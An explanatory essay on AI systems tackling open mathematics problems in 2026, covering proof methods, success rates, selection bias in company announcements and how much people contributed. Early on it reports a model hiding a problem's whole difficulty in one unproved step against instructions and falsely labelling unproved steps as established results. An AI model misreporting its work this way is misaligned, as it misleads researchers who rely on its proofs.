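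Erdős problem 125 shows how the model and AlphaProof work together. One set contains the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and another contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem is whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N*, for every large *N*. The model guessed that they don't and split the proof into four steps, of which AlphaProof proved three. AlphaProof could report which step had failed, but the model had to find a way around it. The model judged the step too big and broke it into smaller claims about scales at which a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4. After several more rounds of editing, AlphaProof proved everything that was left.

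The failed attempts show why the outside check matters. The model often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved step that merely restated the theorem, even when instructed not to. It also wrongly labeled some unproved steps as established results from the literature. Lean counts all of these steps as gaps, but on two problems it couldn't prevent the system from first proving a result about the wrong notion of density.

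Simpler machinery can also solve some of these problems. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic version on the nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved, it solved all nine, at a higher cost on the harder ones. They didn't run it on the other problems, so the test can't show that the two versions are equally good. In *OEIS Open* (2026), newer general models in a simple loop with Lean resolved between 22% and 30% of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, at a similar cost to AlphaProof Nexus, which had proved 9% of them. Better models seem to have made up for the simpler machinery.

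Extra structure around a model still helps on some hard problems. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups, while a generate-and-verify loop built on GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu selected this example too, so it shows only that such a loop can succeed where a model alone fails.

### One model and one prompt

As far as its published history shows, the unit distance disproof needed no such machinery. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the companion paper by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), states that an internal OpenAI model generated the mathematics in one shot. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help improve the presentation. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes the internal model as a general-purpose reasoning model.

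A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate thoughts, its chain of thought, before it answers. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians behind the companion paper, found that most of the thoughts in this case were attempts to construct a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then slowed down at the crucial one and worked out the proof methodically. At one point it reasoned that the best arrangements might involve enormously complicated algebraic numbers and that this could be an opportunity, and it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

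During such a run, the model gets no outside feedback, so it has to recognize most of its own dead ends. The method also needs experts to check the result and enough computing power for a long chain of thought. Computing power can't replace the ability to recognize dead ends. When Feng and colleagues gave earlier versions of Deep Think more and more time on each problem, the results improved a great deal before levelling off, and scores on PhD-level exercises levelled off well below those on Olympiad problems. Further training then cut the computing power needed for the same Olympiad results by a factor of about 100.

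Other systems have since reached similar solutions to the unit distance problem. According to Liu, Anthropic reported days after OpenAI's announcement that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents that worked on the problem using Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. Over 15 rounds, carrying failed attempts and objections forward, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. This is relevant to Hoel's demand for a control because it suggests that a model developed without OpenAI could get most of the way to a disproof, given elaborate support. But the people who ran the system already knew that the conjecture was false, so they had a much better reason to try.

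### The idea behind the unit distance disproof

Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. Moving *a* steps across and *b* steps up from a grid point takes you a distance of √*m*, where *m* = *a*² + *b*². Some values of *m* allow several different moves. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Erdős chose an *m* that allows a great many, so that each point has many others at distance √*m*, and then shrank the grid until √*m* became 1. This gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs at distance 1, for some constant *c*. The exponent exceeds 1 by an amount that shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the same happens with every arrangement.

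You can also treat the point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*. Moving a point by one unit then means adding a number of length one, and you can find such numbers by factoring. For example, 5 is not prime among the complex numbers where *a* and *b* are integers, because 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length one because 3² + 4² = 5². Every other prime that factors this way gives more numbers of length one.

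Algebraic number theory studies infinitely many larger number systems, called number fields, in which one prime can split into many more factors. Those factors combine in more ways, so there can be many more unit steps. In the fields that OpenAI's model used, each number has *f* complex coordinates instead of one. The model took a lattice of these numbers, kept those inside a box of fixed size, and then dropped all but one coordinate of each, which left points in the plane. In these fields, a number with length one in one coordinate has length one in all of them, so a unit step moves a point only slightly in every coordinate and usually keeps it in the box.

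Suppose the box contains about *C*^*f* points, and a typical point has about *c*^*f* others exactly one unit away, where *C* and *c* are now constants greater than 1. The number of such pairs is then about *C*^*f* × *c*^*f*, apart from a factor of two. Since *n* = *C*^*f*, this equals *n*^(1 + log *c*/log *C*). The exponent exceeds 1 by log *c*/log *C*, which no longer shrinks as *f* and *n* grow. This excess is only about 6 × 10^−38 in Alon and colleagues' explicit example, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture.

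Larger fields normally bring complications that cancel the gain. The model avoided this by using an infinite tower of fields in which the complications stay limited. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to construct such towers long before, and mathematicians had used them to design codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions.

Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains why people may have missed the construction. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and let the box grow. Every field then gives the same bound as the original grid, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. The model instead fixed the size of the box and let the field grow. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample among fields of limited size. He had thought of letting them grow, but found this approach intimidating because it takes a lot of time and often fails.

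The original proof used many primes. Sawin realized after reading it that one was enough, which simplified the argument. Within weeks he had published an explicit bound, and another researcher, Emmerich, had written a paper on optimizing such bounds. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) cites both works. Sawin also considered whether the idea would work for two related questions, the unit distance problem in three dimensions and the smallest possible number of different distances between *n* points. He found serious obstacles in both cases.

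### Are the ideas new?

Nearly all the ingredients of the unit distance disproof were already in the literature. Alon and colleagues say the new parts are two short lemmas and the idea of letting the size of the field grow without limit. They differ on how much credit this deserves. Shankar thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found a counterexample if it had spent a similar amount of time looking for one, but that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group without the AI proof. The result surprised Bloom, though slightly less once he learned that it was a counterexample. He thinks a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, which the disproof does not provide.

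Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest sequence of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert can always replace a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2^*k* possibilities, so he suggests a difficulty of roughly 2^*k* + *t*, where *t* is the time the expert then needs to reconstruct the proof. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint is a single bit but worth more than that, since hardly anyone expected a counterexample to exist. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, would be to try number fields of increasing size. The whole sequence seems fairly short to Gowers. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a closely related Erdős problem would need a much longer sequence, because it depended on several surprising ideas.

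Gowers suggested that AI's advantage in May was on problems whose solutions need few hints but require broad knowledge and a willingness to spend time on unlikely approaches. He called this wild speculation and didn't expect it to remain true for long. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss in hindsight as easier than expected.

Aletheia had also found a connection between fields. It calculated eigenweights, certain constants in arithmetic geometry, using algebraic combinatorics, which was unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had left the question open. In August, Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger published a solution of Crouzeix's conjecture. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they credit GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and suggesting a promising lead, and say that they developed the proof themselves. Originality is less certain for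 the ten results that OpenAI released the same month. According to Liu, researchers in the field said that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the relevant zeros of the zeta function stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Liu counts the proof among the October results that would be milestones if correct. Keating's comment suggests that, like the unit distance disproof, it mostly uses familiar tools, combined in a way that number theorists had failed to find. Such a combination can still be a major discovery.

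The Riemann proof may be less familiar, judging by Keating's first impression. If Alpöge is right that the method extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the proof is less likely to be a lucky calculation that works for only one function. Nobody can say much more about its originality until specialists have extracted a readable argument from the Lean files.

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI and human work more systematically, using 11 problems on which AI solutions or substantial progress had been reported. Ding matched each AI document with up to five human papers on the same problem, choosing those closest in length. This gave 31 comparisons, with 58 human papers available. Statistical models then scored every text on six features. For example, one model scored how much a text raises new questions, after being trained on other papers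 to distinguish lists of open problems from ordinary research. The table gives the average difference between the AI and human scores, in standard deviations of the human papers on the same problem. A positive number means the AI texts scored higher.

| Feature of the text | AI minus human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to resolve the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connects different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
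| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| States assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raises further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explains its methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

The second row fits what mathematicians noticed in the unit distance disproof. The first row is less informative because Ding chose the problems for their reported AI successes, while many of the human papers were written while the problems were still open. Ding also stresses that the study compares how people and AI systems present their research in public, and provides no direct evidence of how either thinks. For example, a company announcing a solved problem has little reason to list further questions, even if its model came up with some.

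### Is it only search?

Gowers was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things until it got lucky, without deep insight. He did not claim that this had happened. Liu describes a gradual change. In the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, a computer worked through a finite list of cases that people had drawn up. In later systems such as AlphaEvolve, a trained model decides what to try next, which Liu calls a form of intuition, but it chooses within a narrow space and a program checks every candidate. Liu thinks the recent results from language models differ in nature, but admits that the boundary between clever search and genuine intelligence is debatable.

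Human research is also a search. Tsimerman tried one family of number fields, made no progress and gave up, and most mathematicians have had similar experiences. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who helped create the Go program AlphaGo, argues that trial and error can itself be creative, because a system that accumulates millions of small discoveries eventually reaches ideas that no person has had. So we learn more by asking how much of the guidance in an AI system's search comes from the model, and how much from something outside it, than by asking whether the system searches.

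| System | What it receives from outside during the search | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, AlphaEvolve | A score for every candidate | Variations on earlier programs |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Error messages; whether the proof is complete | The plan, the intermediate steps, a ranking of unfinished proofs |
| Aletheia | Published papers | The proof and the criticism of it |
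| OpenAI's unit distance model | Apparently nothing | All of the guidance |

FunSearch could use a weak model because its scorer was able to reject almost everything the model suggested. The unit distance model had no scorer to show that number fields were promising, so it must have done much of the filtering with its own judgment. How much it did depends partly on the number of attempts. Wood points out that a published success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. If OpenAI had picked this proof out of thousands of failed ones, that selection would have done some of the filtering too.

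Marcus says the Riemann proof relied on Lean and its library, but that doesn't explain every major result. OpenAI's model wrote the unit distance disproof in ordinary language, and mathematicians checked it afterwards. But the model's judgment must have come from its training. Dharna and colleagues write that developers usually train a model on enormous amounts of text first, then use trial and error with rewards to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding. If OpenAI did something similar, automatic grading probably shaped the model's judgment before anyone gave it the problem. A field might then need plenty of automatically checkable tasks to train a model on, even if nobody can automatically check the answers to its open questions.

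## How many attempts lie behind each success?

A system's *success rate* is the number of problems it solved divided by the number it attempted, at a stated budget per problem. AI companies usually publish the solved problems and say little about the rest. This can make a system look much better than it is, because even a system that nearly always fails will solve some problems if it attempts enough of them.

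Suppose a system has a 0.5% chance of solving any given problem, and a company runs it on 700 of them. On average it will solve 700 × 0.005 = 3.5 problems. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995^700, or about 3%, so the company has about a 97% chance of having at least one success to announce. The solutions would be genuine, but a mathematician who read the announcement and gave the system a similar problem would have a 1 in 200 chance of getting a solution.

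Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, and it solved four open questions. Feng and colleagues reported both numbers, which is unusual. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that the public evidence suffers from severe reporting bias because companies announce their successes and not their failures. He adds that they often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing power or the amount of human help.

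OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents its August results as a selection, all on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems and failed, though it hadn't spent much on each.

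Leaving out the failures can make a solution look far cheaper than it was. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports costs for a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem, which is more than 40 times the cost of either successful attempt.

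### The known success rates

| System | Problems | Solved | Rate | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 4 | 0.6% | A preset limit on attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 selected Erdős problems | 2 | 2.9% | $300 and 72 hours per problem |
| Four other models, one attempt each | The same 68 | 0 | 0% | $300 and 72 hours per problem |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | The same 68 | 5 | 7.4% | Over $220,000 in total |
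| OpenAI's October model, full and partial solutions | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per published result |
| The same, full solutions only | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% | As above |
| The same, complete Lean proofs only | About 4,000 | About 156 | 3.9% | As above |
| Best of four systems on First Proof's second batch | 10 with unpublished solutions | 7 | 70% | Tens to hundreds of dollars per problem |

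AlphaProof Nexus proved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, a rate of 2.5%. The lower two rates for October apply the shares that Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October, 63% full solutions and 42% complete Lean proofs, to the 372 results. The budget, from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is an average over the results that OpenAI published. Leech and colleagues put it very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt used about as much, the cost per published result would be nearly eleven times higher.

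The withdrawals hardly affect these rates. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so even if each withdrawal removed a whole family, the rate would fall from 9.3% to 9.2%. OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and one outdated citation among the changes. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals and a Lean share of about 42%.

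More errors probably remain. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof. Even correct results may be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard went through thirty of the manuscripts in his own area of number theory. He found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one that was formally verified in Lean.

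A Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations and found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. The mismatch doesn't affect the success rate, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to learn the method from the paper.

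The success rate of 9.3%, or 372 of 4,000 problems, could be too low or too high. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved more than 372 problems. But several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI didn't respond to this. If the mathematicians are right, the rate might be too high for problems that people care about, since a model could pose mostly questions it could answer. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would resolve much of this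 uncertainty.

According to Leech and colleagues, the model's apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models rank as most important. That is 18% of the ranking, about twice the overall rate, which suggests that the model didn't solve only the easy problems. The comparison is rough because any solution to a famous problem would have been significant enough to publish, which may not be true of obscure problems.

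It is also uncertain how many times OpenAI tried each problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI hasn't released the model, so nobody outside the company can check this. If OpenAI made ten attempts per problem, the success rate per attempt could be far below 9.3%.

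Leech and colleagues point out that 9.3% is well below a success rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A success rate depends on which problems are on the list, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the model got worse. In September, OpenAI had claimed to have solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, without naming them. If the 45% belongs to that claim, the list contained at least about 220 problems, and the company may have chosen them more carefully than the later 4,000. But this is a guess, and a success rate is hard to interpret without the list of problems.

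The table also can't be used to rank the systems or show a trend, because the problems were not chosen or the answers graded in the same way. Aletheia worked on a general list, and experts helped to grade its answers. OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems and made its own claims about them. For the 68 Erdős problems, Epoch asked Thomas Bloom to pick his favourites, based on significance and difficulty, from those still unsolved in August 2026. By then AI companies and hobbyists had been working through the problems on his website for months, so many of the easier ones had already been solved.

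Epoch also counts a problem as solved only if the model produces a proof or disproof in Lean within the budget, which can be much harder than finding the mathematical argument. The original unit distance proof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized. A model could discover a result of that importance and still score zero on this benchmark.

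### Luck or reach?

In the example at the start, every problem had the same small chance of being solved. Epoch's further attempts with Astra, which used larger budgets and varied setups, suggest that the chances differ much more among real problems. Across all attempts, Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. All 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed.

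An average success rate of a few percent can describe a system that solves a handful of problems almost every time and shows no sign of solving the others. For problems like 74, another run would very likely repeat a published success. For problems like 548, a single attempt would fail about two times in three, so a company that can afford repeated attempts will report more successes than one that tries once with the same model.

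More computing power may also allow AI to solve other problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from a much larger effort. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it ran its internal model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and that the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours. Six Millennium problems were open at the time, so this was one success in perhaps ten attempts on some of the hardest questions in mathematics. In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved part of a second Millennium problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examines it.

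### Could earlier models have done the same?

Even a success that a model can repeat may not reflect a new ability, because earlier models might have solved the problem too if anyone had tried them. Hoel raised this objection to the unit distance result, which the mathematician Xiao Ma had reproduced with the public model GPT-5.5 Pro. According to *But Dumbo could already fly?*, Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one. Brown replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Hoel noted that nobody knows whether GPT-5.4 or 5.3 could have done it too.

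The same thing happened in August on a larger scale. One of OpenAI's ten results was a proof that *non-sofic groups* exist. These are algebraic structures that finite permutations can't approximate in a certain sense. People soon got proofs of this from GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable in ordinary chat windows. Levent Alpöge then gave Fable all ten problems, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and within a day it had solved five others. Models already available could therefore solve at least six of the ten. Gary Marcus mocked OpenAI for having no control group. Elliot Glazer suspected that Astra was not much more capable than Sol and that the announcement mostly reflected a concerted effort to get results out of it.

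thezvi agrees that OpenAI should have run Sol on the same problems with a similar budget, but he thinks the sceptics draw the wrong conclusion. Knowing that a problem has fallen to AI is itself a valuable hint. He compares it to computer security, where many models can find a flaw once somebody shows them the right piece of code, while far fewer can find it in a whole system. People had also been running Fable and Sol on problems that nobody had solved, sometimes with good results, but successes there were rarer. In his view the reproductions show that the older models were better than people had thought, and say nothing against Astra.

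If the prompt says that a solution exists, the model may keep going when it would otherwise give up. Ma's prompt also said that the conjecture was false, so the model didn't need to try to prove it. Alpöge's generic prompt seems to have given Fable neither hint. But Alpöge knew which ten problems to choose, so he didn't have to spend money on the hundreds that Fable might have failed to solve. OpenAI has also benefited from hints of this kind. It says it started work on the Millennium problems after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two of them.

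An assurance that a problem is solvable may be worth less than it seems, since anyone can give it whether or not it is true. OpenAI came close to giving one in its prompt for the October problems. According to thezvi, it told the model that even if a problem was "open", the model was meant to resolve it. The model got this instruction for all 4,000 problems and failed to solve most of them.

Even Fable's score of five out of ten is hard to interpret without knowing how often Astra would solve the same ten problems again. Some of them may be like problem 548, which Astra solved once in three attempts. Fable would be almost level with Astra if Astra reproduced only six or seven of its own results, but far behind if Astra reproduced all ten every time.

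A fair control gives several models the same unsolved problems and the same budget before anyone knows which problems will be solved. FrontierMath Erdős comes close to this. Epoch ran three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1) on all 68 problems. Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. That difference alone would be weak evidence, but Astra also solved the same two problems in every later attempt, while the four other models made eight attempts on them and failed each time. On these two problems, then, Astra could do something at this budget that the others couldn't, although this may be partly because it is better at writing Lean.

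Quantum computing provides a smaller example of the same kind. About a month before OpenAI's August announcement, Henry Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem he had left open in 2016, and it didn't get very far. Astra solved it, and so did Fable once Alpöge asked it to. In this case the newer models did better than the older one, but it took OpenAI's announcement for anyone to find out that Fable could solve the problem.

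### When "open" means neglected

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but it tests literature search, so those ten results don't show whether GPT-5 could have found the proofs itself.

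A problem can also be open because hardly anyone has tried it. Erdős posed problem 1102, about whole numbers with no repeated prime factor, in 1981. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody commented on the problem's page until October 2025, and that the first commenter, van Doorn, posted progress towards an answer a few weeks later without using AI. Feng and colleagues found that most of the open problems Aletheia solved were quite elementary, although they had been open for decades. They rated three of the four solutions as having negligible novelty and the fourth as having minor novelty. They left out another solved problem, number 397, after discovering that it was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

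Epoch designed another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, partly to separate such cases from important ones. Mathematicians sort its problems into tiers of significance. A specially written program can check answers to each problem, though nobody knew a solution when the problem was chosen. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says the benchmark should also supply a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. When Epoch expanded the benchmark to 50 problems in July 2026, it ran each model four times on each problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run.

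The most prominent success so far concerns Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody had found one with 668 rows until a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution in August, crediting three people and Claude. Epoch AI has marked the problem as solved by AI, but only provisionally, because the people may turn out to have contributed much of the central idea. People working closely with AI have solved several other problems, and Epoch now labels these separately.

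The benchmark has some weaknesses as a measure of how many attempts lie behind each success. Epoch stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website in June. OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs, so it could make any number of private attempts and announce only the successes. Epoch has also removed problems after reconsidering their importance. One of them already had an AI-generated solution when Epoch explained that no solution would have been publishable on its own. Epoch may well be right, but judging importance after the fact encourages the habit Aaronson complained about, of finding a problem less impressive once AI has solved it. Finally, the benchmark covers only problems whose answers a program can check, which leaves out many results. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results were counterexamples, and the great majority were general proofs.

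First Proof avoids the problem of neglect in another way. Its questions come from mathematicians who have solved them but never posted the solutions online, so a model can't find the answers in an old paper. Each question was also interesting enough for a working mathematician to spend time on. Some were also hard for people. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the ten problems in the first batch had been open for years before their contributors solved them.

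For the second batch, the organizers tested four AI systems under controlled conditions, using models that were public by 28 May 2026. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and clarity. Tao reports that at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, where a pass meant that the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. This result counts the best of the four systems on each problem, so a user who picked one system would have done no better and probably somewhat worse. People had also solved every problem in the batch, which isn't true of the problems on Bloom's list. With those qualifications, this test is the best available evidence that AI could already do a large share of ordinary proof-finding in the spring of 2026, before OpenAI's August and October results.

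### What a low rate means

Together, First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős suggest that AI often solves problems that a specialist can solve, but seldom solves important ones that specialists have failed to solve. Epoch describes AI breakthroughs on problems like Bloom's 68 as real but still fairly uncommon. Someone with a particular hard question can't yet count on AI to answer it, at least not for a few hundred dollars.

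A low success rate doesn't show that AI is worse than people at such problems. Epoch didn't give the same problems to mathematicians, and a mathematician who spent 72 hours on one of Bloom's favourites would almost certainly fail too. The statistician Nate Silver asked how the August results compared with what human mathematicians would have produced with the same money and strong incentives. thezvi guesses that extra money would achieve little in the short run, because good mathematicians are scarce, already work hard and need a long time to become familiar with a new problem. An AI company can start on thousands of problems at once, which is how a model that failed on more than nine in ten could still produce the largest collection of new mathematical results that anyone had ever released in a day.

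Such a system is more useful when a failed attempt wastes little time and computing power. If Lean can reject a wrong proof, a failed attempt wastes only the computing power that went into it. Without Lean, experts have to find the errors, and in October they faced hundreds of manuscripts at once. Similarly, in AI research, when a short test can expose a bad idea, a company can let a system try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work. But if testing an idea means training a large model for weeks, the company can test only a few, and a success rate of 9% would be a serious handicap.

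## How much of the research did people do?

OpenAI says it got most of its October results by giving one prompt to one AI agent. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks. Both produced open-problem results, but a result that depended on a person's guidance is weaker evidence that AI can do research without any. A person can contribute four things:

1. The problem: deciding which question deserves the effort.
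2. The line of attack: deciding which ideas or tools to try.
3. Corrections: noticing mistakes and dead ends, and changing course.
4. The final judgment: deciding that the result is right and worth having.

A system with research autonomy would have to supply all four itself.

It can be hard to tell afterwards what people contributed and what the AI did. In late 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human input. He labelled every paragraph of the resulting paper as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* pointed out that even with these labels, the line between human and AI contributions is unclear, because someone also has to write the prompt and select and correct the output.

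### Results from a single prompt

In April 2026 Liam Price, one of the two enthusiasts who had posted the proof for problem 333, got a solution to an Erdős problem from ChatGPT with one prompt. Delo's *Že med študijem je sanjal, da bo nekoč dokazal Riemannovo hipotezo* uses him as its example of an amateur without deep knowledge of the subject, and Alpöge as its example of the opposite. Price's lack of expertise helps show how much ChatGPT did on its own. Erdős posed the problem, but someone who doesn't know a field well can hardly suggest an approach or correct a proof, so ChatGPT must have done both.

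OpenAI's October model worked much the same way, although its prompt also included the goal of resolving each problem. People did more at the end, when OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish and outside mathematicians began to read them.

In Anthropic's August work on the zeta function, Claude kept going for longer and corrected its own course hundreds of times. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reports that it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 subordinate copies of itself vet its approaches. Anthropic's staff did little more than encourage it, for example by telling it to "believe in itself". Claude raised the proportion of the function's zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate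 the findings. Two mathematicians examined the result.

### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI spent far more on the Navier–Stokes equations. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that the run, which also covered other problems, began on 1 September with millions of dollars of computing power. The agents had a solution after about 88 hours. That left little time for people to study and correct the agents' mathematics. Scientific American explains that in this solution the speed of the fluid becomes infinite at some points. Nestor Guillen of New York University told AFP that an AI produced the result on its own, whereas a researcher produced the Riemann proof with AI assistance (reported in Știrile ProTV's *Ipoteza Riemann, rezolvată?*).

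It is less certain whether people supplied the line of attack. Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge had been using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. The dispute is mostly about credit, but if somebody told the agents which method to use, the result would be weaker evidence of automated research, since finding the method may be the hardest part. The rumour that prompted OpenAI to start was a much smaller hint, since the agents still had to find a proof.

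The Clay Institute had already decided that a solution would be worth having when it offered a prize for one in 2000. OpenAI said that Lean had certified the proof, but a team of mathematicians noticed that the code didn't match the accompanying paper.

### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude existed. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that he dreamed of solving it, and as a student he learned the tools he thought he might need.

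Alpöge describes the work in a four-page letter with a timeline that he says Claude compiled (Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026)). The timeline begins on 6 October with the entry "Stepanov determinant". By 20 October Alpöge and Claude were trying several approaches, including the distribution of the primes. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when they combined several methods, and a day later they had the generalized hypothesis too (HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026)). The blogger thezvi reads the first entry as a reference to an announcement by OpenAI, which published its October results that day. If so, part of the starting point came from another company's AI.

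In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation there doesn't have too many solutions, he constructed another polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. For example, (*x* − 1)²(*x* − 3)² has degree 4 and two zeros, each counting twice. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If each of *N* solutions is a zero that counts *m* times, then *N* × *m* can't exceed *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. The number *m* is called the multiplicity, and a larger *m* gives a better bound. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but they can't differentiate whole numbers in the same way.

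Alpöge and Claude therefore needed a substitute for multiplicity. Alpöge writes that he had Claude combine two ideas from a toy problem and guided it to a setting where the same tricks might work. This led them to consider a chain of theta lifts, each of which would imitate multiplicity. Theta lifts turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then suggested using about √*X* lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*.

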